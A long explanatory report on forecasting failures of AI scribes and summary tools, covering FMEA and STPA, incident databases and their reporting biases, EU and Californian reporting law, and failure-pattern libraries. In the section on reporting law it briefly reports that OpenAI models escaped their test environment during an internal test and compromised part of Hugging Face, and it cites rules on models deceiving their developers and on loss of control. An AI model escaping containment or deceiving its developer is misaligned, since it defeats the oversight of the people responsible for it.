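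Their priorities differed even more. The first team's RPNs ranged from 12 to 168 and the second's from 32 to 576, and no failure was in both teams' top five. If the trust had acted on every failure with an RPN of at least 168, it would have addressed three of the first team's failures and 34 of the second's. With a threshold of 200, it would have addressed none of the first team's.

Team membership may explain part of this. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second had four pharmacists instead of two and added two pharmacy reviews to its flowchart. People tend to list what they see at work, so a council team of only social workers would probably miss failures that a court lawyer or a records clerk would notice.

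The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed, by a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The first team found 17 of the 50 failures on the second team's list, or 34%. If it found the same share of all possible failures, its own list of 50 implies a total of about 147. The two lists together contained 83 different failures, or 56% of that total. The true total is probably higher, because some failures are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap. On this estimate, a second team finds many more failures, but two teams together still miss many.

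### Adapting the method to AI

Most people who assess the social and ethical risks of AI have little experience of FMEA. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 of them at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA with the example of a car tyre, then asked how it might apply to an AI system the participant had already assessed.

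The interviewees liked the structure of failure mode and effects analysis, especially since many of their companies had no systematic process. But they doubted that they could list every failure of such new technology, and some couldn't see how to divide a large model into functions. Unlike a tyre, which has specific functions such as holding air and gripping the road, a language model uses much the same machinery to summarise a home visit and to write a poem, so an analyst has to list its uses instead of its parts.

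Several interviewees also found that FMEA didn't prompt them to think about the people around the system. A team could go through every step of the scribe's software without asking whether a frightened child would speak while it was recording. Scoring was another problem. One researcher said of future risks, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". These were first impressions from people who had not carried out an FMEA, so they show where the method may be hard to use but not how well it would work.

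Engineers have since produced a version for machine learning. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists failures and remedies for each. For instance, if a request for data takes too long, developers may train a model on data from the wrong season. The remedy is to specify when and where to collect the data. Schmitt works for an autonomous vehicle company, where a model trained only on summer roads would be dangerous.

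In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) added a preliminary step to define the problem and analyse the hazards of the whole system, and another to establish the correct answers or rewards that a model learns from. They also rewrote the scoring criteria because the traditional ones were ambiguous when applied to machine learning.

This version would help a company that builds scribes more than a council that buys one, because eight of the original eleven steps come before deployment and the council controls none of them. The council can't change how the developer collected training data, but it can decide how long its staff have to check each draft. The new preliminary step could cover working conditions like these if the developer knows about them, but a developer that expects the product to be used in clinics would probably not consider a social worker's caseload.

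### Language models as assistants

An FMEA takes a lot of staff time. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate of 96 hours, based on an average of eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, report that staff at a Finnish children's hospital proposed 19 processes for analysis but completed only eight. Seven of the others fell through because participants had no time. The completed analyses were much shorter than the average Westgard quotes, but also less thorough. In one, three people spent three hours on the introduction of a new electronic record system in intensive care and listed seven failure modes.

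A language model can produce a longer list in minutes. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool that uses AI to plan cancer treatment. Human teams had already analysed the tool, and one earlier study listed 290 failure modes. Physicists, engineers and software developers asked four language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for failures those teams had missed.

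The models proposed 190 failure modes. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study, and all three involved people failing to check the tool's work. The highest, at 360, was staff skipping a quality check because they assumed that the system or a colleague had already done it. The other two were everyone leaving the responsibility to somebody else, and nobody having the job of checking the outlines the AI draws on a scan.

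A council would want these kinds of failure on its list, and it is encouraging that models suggested them. It is less clear how new they were. An earlier analysis had included the omission of a necessary quality check, but Nair and colleagues counted the skipped check as new because it had a different cause.

The models were much worse at scoring. Their average RPN for the 79 failures was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher RPN when two models proposed the same failure. But the models also ranked the failures differently. Nair and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings at 0.53, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is what chance would produce. A hospital that used the models' scores to decide what to fix first would have done little better,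 by the experts' standards, than choosing at random.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) found the same combination in other work: language models speed up drafting an FMEA and suggest new failures, but they score failures inconsistently and need people to validate the results. Newer models may do better, but they would still lack information that no manual contains, such as whether the second person to sign a form actually checks it.

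Nair and colleagues showed the highest-ranked failures to two groups of users in South Africa. The users agreed that people might assume the tool had checked everything, but they thought a skipped check was unlikely at their hospitals, where physicists were responsible for checking the plans and cancer doctors reviewed them again. They were more worried about someone accidentally exporting the wrong version of a plan, which the experts had ranked only ninth. As with the clinic's worksheet, the failures seemed plausible in a new place but the priorities changed.

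The study did not track which of the 79 failures later happened, so it did not test foresight. Most had not occurred at the South African hospitals. The models may have found serious gaps in the earlier analyses or added dozens of false alarms that staff now have to read.

### Starting from control instead of failure

Some safety engineers think FMEA focuses on the wrong causes of accidents. They prefer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed from her theory of accidents. Its defenders argue that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) makes this argument and presents cost as the main obstacle to wider use.

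An accident can happen even when every part works. Suppose a council deletes the recording of a visit after 30 days, as its privacy policy requires, and sends the mother her assessment on day 40, within its deadline. Neither step has failed, but together they leave her without a recording if she disputes the note. The council's staff might have thought of this themselves, as in the worksheet above, but an FMEA would not have led them to it, because it examines each step separately.

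STPA has four steps. First, the analyst decides which losses to prevent, such as a court removing a child because of a false record. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For example, a social worker controls what goes into the record, and a manager controls how much time the social worker has. Third, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions, and fourth, explains how each could come about.

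Analysts look for unsafe actions in four ways. For the social worker's task of checking and approving a draft, they might find these:

| Way an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone doesn't take it when it is needed | The social worker leaves the draft unapproved, and a colleague visits the family that night without a record |
| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | The social worker approves a draft that omits the child's remark |
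| Someone takes it too early or too late | The social worker checks the draft two weeks after the visit, having forgotten the details |
| Someone stops too soon or continues too long | The social worker checks the first page and approves the rest unread |

An FMEA of the scribe might well have found the second example. The first and third are easier to overlook because the software has produced a good draft. The fourth step is to ask why a social worker would stop after one page. It may be because the manager sees only the number of approvals and so has no reason to allow more time.

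Analysts can turn each hazard into a rule by stating the opposite. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, does this for the hazard that an AI's abilities outgrow its safeguards. The resulting rule is that the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the AI can do. A similar rule for the council would be to keep each recording until the person concerned has seen the note.

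STPA doesn't estimate how likely anything is, so it can't help a council decide whether to spend its money on staff or on microphones. The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed liked that it began with the people affected and what they could lose, but thought it would be harder to learn than FMEA. One ethicist warned that the diagrams would replace social life with inadequate proxies. For example, an arrow from "social worker" to "family" can represent a visit, but not why the family fears the social worker.

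Language models can also assist with STPA, but they then become part of the system that needs analysing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards included a report emailed with unresolved errors and instructions to the model that changed between runs. A council that used such a tool to assess its scribe would need someone to check the assessment, for much the same reasons it needs someone to check the scribe.

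Defenders of STPA have a good explanation of why FMEA would miss some failures, but this doesn't show that STPA would catch more of them in practice. A fair test would have one team use FMEA and another use STPA before a council introduced a scribe, then count how many of the later failures each team had listed.

### The case for mapping the process

FMEA's supporters can accept much of this criticism and still recommend the method. Goodrum and Varkey (2017), in *Prevention is better*, argue that healthcare uses FMEA too little, given its record in engineering. For *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Shebl, Franklin and colleagues interviewed 21 people who led medicines safety work in British hospitals. They found that users valued the structure and teamwork but disliked the time it took and the subjective scores.

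Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, advise against using FMEA's numerical scores to set priorities, but say that mapping a process with people from several professions "seems valuable". Their own research supports this distinction. The two antibiotic teams disagreed about most failures and nearly all the scores, but they mapped the same basic process, and a researcher who observed the wards for two weeks identified the same main steps.

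Mapping a process can be useful even if the list of failures that follows is incomplete. If social workers, managers and lawyers mapped the path of a home visit from the recording to the courtroom, they might discover that each group thought another was checking the draft. They could fix this without scoring it. Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams discuss failures without turning them into numbers, partly because people may start working to lower the RPN instead of protecting patients. They also recommend that teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own memories. The antibiotic teams might then have remembered omitted doses.

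If FMEA's value lies in the discussion, as this defence holds, a completed worksheet is worth much less to people who weren't there. A council that downloads a hospital's analysis gets the list and the scores, which are the least reliable parts, but misses the discussion. It would have to map its own process to get the main benefit.

Supporters could also object that a hit rate is an unfair measure of a method meant to prevent failures. Suppose the scribe would have ten failures in its first year, and the council's team lists six of them and then prevents four of those six. Only two of the six failures that still occur were on the list, so the hit rate is 33% instead of 60%, even though the analysis worked. The antibiotic and radiotherapy studies avoided this problem because the incidents came before the lists. Anyone testing FMEA on future failures will need to record which entries the team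 acted on, and preferably compare the results with a similar office that made no changes.

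## What AI incident databases can and cannot forecast

People who list possible failures from memory can miss common ones, as the antibiotic teams did with omitted doses. An incident database shows them failures that happened to others. A council about to buy an AI scribe could search several public collections for AI summaries that went wrong in hospitals or law firms, and add what it finds to its own list. The records can show that a failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often, because nobody records the times the AI worked properly or the errors nobody noticed.

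### Who enters the cases

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database from reports that people send in, mostly news articles, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database contained 1,366 incidents based on 5,499 reports in March 2026. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 1,460 incidents by the middle of the year. People had by then sent in 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read about an incident and submit the article, though some set up keyword alerts. Human editors then decide whether the article describes a distinct incident.

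The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates this work. A news platform supplies groups of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked, but many entries overlap. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first report can create a second entry. It also picks up articles about general trends. When the researchers searched it for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend articles, three individual cases remained.

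A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, also accepts submissions from the public. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's cases by cause and type of risk, so adding the two together would count the same cases twice. The OECD monitor probably shares many cases with the AI Incident Database, because both rely on news.

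Every entry in the AI Incident Database has basic details such as the date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people harmed. The fields for the sector and the type of failure are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that these are blank in most reports. A council looking for cases in which a reviewer missed an error therefore couldn't rely on a filter and would have to read the descriptions one by one.

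### What counts as an incident

The collections and the laws define an incident differently. The table summarises definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare.

| Definition | What it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Included |
| OECD monitor | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Excluded, but the monitor lists hazards separately |
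| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes harm or could cause it | Included once public |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Excluded |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harm, death or injury after someone steals or loses control of a powerful model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Excluded, except for the deception |

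The social worker who deleted an invented report of suicidal ideation had a near miss. It could qualify for the AI Incident Database, but it would be at most a hazard for the OECD monitor and would not count under the EU definition. AIAAIC could include it only because researchers interviewed the social worker and published what they heard. If a forecaster finds such cases in one collection and none in another, the difference might therefore come from the definitions rather than from how often the failure happens.

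The definitions also leave unclear how to count a failure that recurs. Suppose a faulty update to an AI scribe adds an invented allergy to 3,000 medical notes. An editor could reasonably record one incident or 3,000. A single entry in the AI Incident Database may cover one victim or hundreds, so two years with the same number of incidents could involve very different amounts of harm.

### The missing denominator

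Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. We can write this as:

**Reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported**

An incident database gives only the number on the left. The invented figures below show how misleading it can be to compare two sectors on this number alone.

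| | Medicine | Social work |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 |
| AI summaries in the year | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported incidents per 100,000 summaries | 2 | 10 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 2% |
| All incidents | 400 | 500 |
| All incidents per 100,000 summaries | 20 | 500 |

Medicine has 40 reports and social work has 10, but the reported rate in medicine is only a fifth of the rate in social work because doctors use AI much more. If social workers also report a smaller share of their incidents, say a fifth of the share that doctors report, the true rate in social work is 25 times as high as in medicine. Different reporting habits could reverse the result. If people reported 1% of the medical incidents and 50% of the social work ones, the true rates would be 200 per 100,000 in medicine and 20 per 100,000 in social work. A forecaster who has only the report counts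 can't tell which field is more dangerous.

Some AI companies publish how much their products are used. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced 100 million miles of driving in July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026, so anyone with its crash records can calculate a crash rate. Hospitals, law firms and councils don't publish similar totals for the AI summaries they use.

A large set of incidents has the same problem as a small one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The most common harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 cases, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use.

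Jiao and colleagues use "prevalence" to mean how often something appears in their corpus, not how often it happens among all children who encounter AI, so these figures don't show that AI sexualises four times as many children as it makes dependent. The two rates differ because some harms are much more visible. In 2023, students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates and passed them around, so a journalist had victims, witnesses and images to report on. A child may slowly become dependent on a chatbot without anything newsworthy ever happening.

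### Why a wrong summary seldom becomes news

An AI failure has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Any of them could exclude the case of the hypothetical tenant, whose advice letter left out her landlord's promise to fix the heating.

| What has to happen | Why the tenant's case may go no further |
|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | The letter reads well, so she doesn't realise that anything is missing |
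| Someone recognises that AI was involved | She blames her lawyer or her own memory |
| A record of the failure survives | The tool deletes the audio after 30 days |
| Someone reports it | The firm has to keep her affairs confidential and would rather not advertise its mistake |
| The database picks up the report | No journalist is interested in a dispute over heating |
| The report fits the database's definition | An editor can't tell from it what the AI did |

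If half the cases that reached each of the six filters got through, only one in 64 would reach the database. The share could be much lower for private summaries, since few people compare a letter with a recording.

Rebecca Green's case got further because she read the letter, knew that the sentence about mushrooms was false, received an apology and spoke to a national broadcaster. Failures that happen in public face fewer obstacles to being recorded. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Judges also publish decisions describing invented citations that lawyers have submitted, so these can be added to a database much more easily than bad advice letters.

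Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to overrepresent sudden, dramatic harms that English-language media report, and to underrepresent slow or diffuse ones. The gender slant in summaries of care records is an extreme example of a diffuse harm, because it can't be seen in any single record.

### What the records can establish

If a law firm's partners doubt that an AI scribe would invent a damaging fact, a colleague can use an incident database to show them a case in which one did. Someone still has to read the sources, because the AI Incident Database records alleged harms, and an entry may describe a lawsuit that the company is contesting.

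The absence of a failure from a database is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the filters remove so many cases. Jiao and colleagues found no incidents for 14 of the types of harm to individual children in their codebook, including desensitisation and impersonation. A council that dropped a failure from its list because no database contained it would be treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

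The databases are most useful to forecasters for finding failures that nobody had thought to list. Sidhu and colleagues cite *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, a 2025 comparison that found gaps between the risks AI developers assumed and the harm AI caused in practice. Jiao and colleagues started with categories of harm that other researchers had developed mainly for adults, but in a trial run, some real incidents didn't fit. They added types such as compulsive use and over-reliance, which later accounted for many of the incidents.

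In the same study, failures of deployment, governance and everyday use accounted for 779 incidents (59%), and technical failures of the model for 196 (15%). This suggests that a team should list failures in the workplace as well as in the software. But two researchers who coded the same incidents agreed only moderately about the type of failure, scoring 0.67 where 1 is perfect agreement. That is below the usual threshold of 0.8 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional. The corpus also reflects the biases of news coverage, so the percentages would be a poor guide to dividing a council's budget.

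### Counting a trend

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to study trends despite these problems. The analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods and compares the results. The best estimates come directly from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. Otherwise, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the experts' range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst should give no estimate.

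They tried this on US users who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

By these estimates, each conversation became safer, but people had so many more of them that the total number of bad responses still grew. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12 over the same period, so someone who looked only at the database could have concluded that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

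Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating". They call a trend "escalating" if use and harm per use both rise, "concentrating" if harm per use rises while use falls, and "receding" if both fall. In this case, they gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59% after allowing for the uncertainty in their estimates. They gave "escalating" 10% and outcomes too close to classify 32%. They relied on figures from OpenAI and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly.

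The databases contributed little to this result beyond examples and a minimum number of harms, which was tiny compared with the millions of conversations in the estimate. The minimum was also unstable. Two of the 2025 entries described large groups of users or chatbots instead of individual cases, so the estimated number of harms in the matching entries rose from two to at least 10,014.

A council could similarly ask how many of the home visits its staff summarise with an AI scribe each year lead to a false statement in a child's file. The supplier could probably provide the number of summaries. No database could supply the number with false statements, so the council would have to estimate it by comparing a sample of files with their recordings.

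Incident counts are better suited to comparing two periods than two fields. If journalists notice one in 100 failures in both years, the trend is still correct. But there is no reason to expect them to notice the same share of failures in medicine as in social work. A rising count in medicine might therefore be good evidence of a trend there without being evidence of the level of risk in social work.

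### Forecasting future incidents

Incident forecasting estimates how many incidents will happen next, which goes further than measuring a trend. In their July 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues found that incident analysis in AI safety was still at an early stage and was mostly used to find causes or general patterns. Forecasting is already established in aviation, epidemiology, shipping and cybersecurity, where analysts use past records to predict which types of incident will occur and how often.

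Krawczyk and colleagues cite a cybersecurity study that found 11,497 incidents worldwide in the 18 months to March 2025, an average of about 1,916 a quarter. They also cite forecasts of between 1,782 and 2,080 a quarter through 2026. These forecasts are close to what one would get by assuming that the recent rate will continue, which can work well when conditions change slowly. Many cyber attacks go unreported, so the forecasts cover only the incidents that people will record.

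Incidents are easier to forecast in aviation than in AI. Airlines count their flights, so an analyst can calculate an incident rate and multiply it by the number of flights planned for next year. Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, which makes last year's rate a reasonable guide to next year's.

Chatbots changed much faster in the self-harm example. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 60% of ChatGPT's responses to such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, compared with 8% from October. A forecaster who assumed the July rate would hold through the end of the year would have overestimated the later rate more than sevenfold. Use also grew about sevenfold, from roughly 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. A forecaster would have needed to predict both changes to estimate the number of incidents accurately, and incident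 records alone would not have helped predict either.

Harms from AI scribes could be easier to forecast than harms from chatbots if a hospital kept the same version of a scribe for several years and counted the summaries it produced. For a council that has just bought a scribe, the supplier's next update and the next round of staff cuts could matter more to a forecast than anything in last year's records.

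### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, because it doesn't depend on journalists. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system that should help authorities to identify harmful patterns. The deadlines, which the European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out, depend on the harm:

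- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of EU law
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

These deadlines run from when the provider (or, in some cases, the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The provider must also investigate and correct the problem, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. But a provider won't become aware of an omission in a social worker's note unless somebody notices it and reports it to them.

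The duty has little practical effect so far. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the start date for most of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). But an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendment postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products such as machinery and medical devices. It doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, but a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems can hardly operate before those rules apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties.

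AI systems already on the market may remain exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will cover them only if their design changes significantly after the new date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Many AI summary tools may fall outside Article 73. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and some systems that affect access to essential services. A tool that writes up a lawyer's meeting doesn't obviously resemble any of these, although one whose summaries help decide who receives care might. For AI medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

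A near miss would not count even for a high-risk tool, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague. Suppose a false note about drug use causes a patient weeks of distress but costs them no money. One company might classify this as serious harm to health and another might not, so their reports would differ even if their tools made the same errors.

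Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that their reports should include related patterns from monitoring, which can include data on near misses. Near misses are therefore reported only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

Whether an AI incident must be reported can depend on the wording of such rules. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office. The incident was reportable under EU law, but similar incidents in future may not be, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold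 and Llerena (2026) argue that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

Reports under these laws may not help outside forecasters much. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of leading AI developers and don't require public disclosure. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had mandatory reporting specifically for AI incidents.

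### Whether to report near misses too

Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase to make organisations report near misses and all AI incidents, whatever their severity.

Reports of near misses would provide much more evidence. In the invented office that produces 1,000 summaries a year, reviewers catch 50 material errors and five others lead to harmful decisions. A regulator that received reports of both would have 55 cases to study instead of five. Most of the additional cases would arrive sooner, before anyone had deleted the recording, so investigators would be more likely to find the cause. Wider reporting could also reveal problems that seem minor in each case but are serious in total.

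The main objection to requiring doctors to report near misses is the amount of work. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they assessed. At that rate, the 31 doctors would have had to report about 200 near misses a month. They would have had less time to check the next draft, and the regulator would have needed many more staff to read the reports. Each report might also contain private information about a patient.

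Wider reporting could also mislead forecasters. A council with careful reviewers would catch and report more errors than one where staff approved everything unread, so it would look more dangerous. Staff who feared discipline might correct errors without reporting them, as social workers may do already. Managers judged by the number of reports might discourage staff from making them.

Some of these problems depend on how a government designs the system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats whether reporters are anonymous, who receives their reports and whether reporting is mandatory as separate decisions. A social worker who would never report her own mistake to a regulator might report it anonymously to a body with no power to punish her.

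It is probably most practical to require reports of serious harm and make reports of near misses voluntary and anonymous. The near-miss reports would then help people discover new failures, but nobody should use them to rank councils or estimate rates. Suppliers could also publish how many summaries their tools produce in each sector. This would take far less work than reporting every near miss and give forecasters a denominator without revealing anything about a client.

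## Libraries of failure patterns shared between sectors

A council searching an incident database for faulty AI summaries would have to read each report and work out what the cases have in common. The editors of a pattern library have already done this. They group cases that share a causal path, describe the path once and state the conditions it depends on. Medical textbooks do much the same with patient files, explaining what causes a disease, who is at risk and which symptoms rule it out.

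### Precedents in architecture and software

The form of a pattern library comes from architecture. In *A Pattern Language* (1977), Christopher Alexander and his colleagues described 253 recurring problems in the design of towns, buildings and rooms, each with a solution that builders could adapt. In one pattern, the problem is that people tend to use rooms with daylight from two sides and leave rooms lit from only one side empty. The solution is to put windows on at least two sides. The book marks each pattern with two asterisks, one or none to show how confident the authors were that it holds generally. Software engineers adopted the format in the 1990s for recurring problems in program design.

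Software security is a closer precedent, because its patterns describe failures. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs two lists. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products, such as Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake behind such flaws. The type behind Heartbleed is an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads outside the memory it was meant to use.

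The CVE entry matters to people who run the faulty version of OpenSSL, while the CWE entry can help someone who writes software for hospital scanners and has never used OpenSSL, because it describes the mistake, its consequences and ways to find and prevent it. It also lists languages in which the mistake is common, such as C, which doesn't automatically check the limits of memory. This is a support condition, since programmers whose language does check them have much less to worry about.

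A programmer can find an out-of-bounds read, one of the software weaknesses listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), by examining the code, because it happens entirely inside the program. A library of AI failures would lack this advantage. An error in an AI summary does harm only if people miss it and rely on the summary, and nobody can learn from the code whether they will.

### What exists for AI

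The AI Incident Database's "variant" category resembles a failure pattern but has a narrower purpose. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed it because some AI systems fail repeatedly and editors can't write up every case. If facial recognition at a checkpoint misidentified 200 people, editors could write one full entry and file the other 199 cases as variants.

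*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) keeps the rule that a variant must involve the same system as the original incident and have similar causes and harms. Even an identical false sentence from another company's scribe would therefore not be a variant of Rebecca Green's case. Editors could link the two as "related incidents", but the guide warns against treating the link as proof of a common cause. The guide also normally excludes hallucinations that never leave private drafting, which may rule out the false report of suicidal ideation that a social worker deleted. A pattern library needs such near misses because they show what stopped the failure.

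Software can match new reports to existing incidents very accurately, but it matches events rather than causes. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues used 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. Their best model put the right incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a traditional keyword method. In one of their examples, two news stories about the same Amazon warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear repellent both mention the warehouse, the workers and the spray. Green's letter and a false statement in a child's file would share hardly any words, even if the same kind of failure produced both. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causal mechanisms.

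*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which classifies incidents by what the AI system was for, how it worked and which technical fault led to the harm. Outsiders usually know the goal but not the fault. The analyst therefore looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely method and then the likely fault. The analyst labels each conclusion "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential".

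This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it makes the labels weak evidence that a failure has recurred. Suppose analysts have attributed three scribe errors to misheard audio. Those cases give someone classifying a fourth error, whose cause is unknown, a reason to choose the same label. If they do, the database will seem to contain four cases of mishearing. The taxonomy also covers only technical causes, so it has no category for a reviewer who missed the error. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied this or any other taxonomy to the whole database.

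*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to recording a causal path. It compiles 487 records about AI agents, systems that can take actions such as deleting files or sending emails. Each record has required fields for what triggered the event, how independently the system acted, which safeguards existed and whether anyone suffered real harm. If the source doesn't give an answer, the curator enters "unknown".

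The field that records who acted is particularly relevant to summaries. In 36 records, a person acted on what the AI had produced, and real harm followed in 31 (86%). In the 380 records where the agent itself acted, the figure was 33%. Many of the agent records describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was hurt, whereas a person's misplaced trust may become public only after it has caused harm, so the difference doesn't show that people are more dangerous than agents.

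Making a field required doesn't help when nobody has published the information needed to fill it. The registry doesn't record whether safeguards worked in 390 of its 487 cases, or which tools the agent had access to in any of them. One curator settled the labels, and a second person could see them while checking, so we don't know how often two people labeling independently would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

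The registry can still show what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with 1,054 security tests for agents. All of the tests involved an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures that happened without one.

The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, uses a format like Alexander's but lists remedies more than failures. Its entry *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* gives the context, problem, solution, benefits and drawbacks of that method. This helps a team that already wants to look for risks, but not one that wants to know how a scribe might go wrong. The entry's known uses, in military procedures and at the carmakers Ford and Toyota, show that the method is well established but not that it prevents ethical failures in AI.

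*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 150 incidents in systems with several AI components into 23 failure modes and pairs these with remedies. Paul and Nandy then caused each failure in a test system to measure how well the remedies worked. In one of the 150 incidents, a company changed the model that indexed its documents but not the one that interpreted users' questions. The system began retrieving irrelevant documents, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. In the tests, automatic quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures like this. A hospital could have the same fault in a tool that summarises old records. But the catalogue covers only technical failures, so it can't help the hospital judge whether its doctors would notice the fault.

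### Whether people classify cases alike

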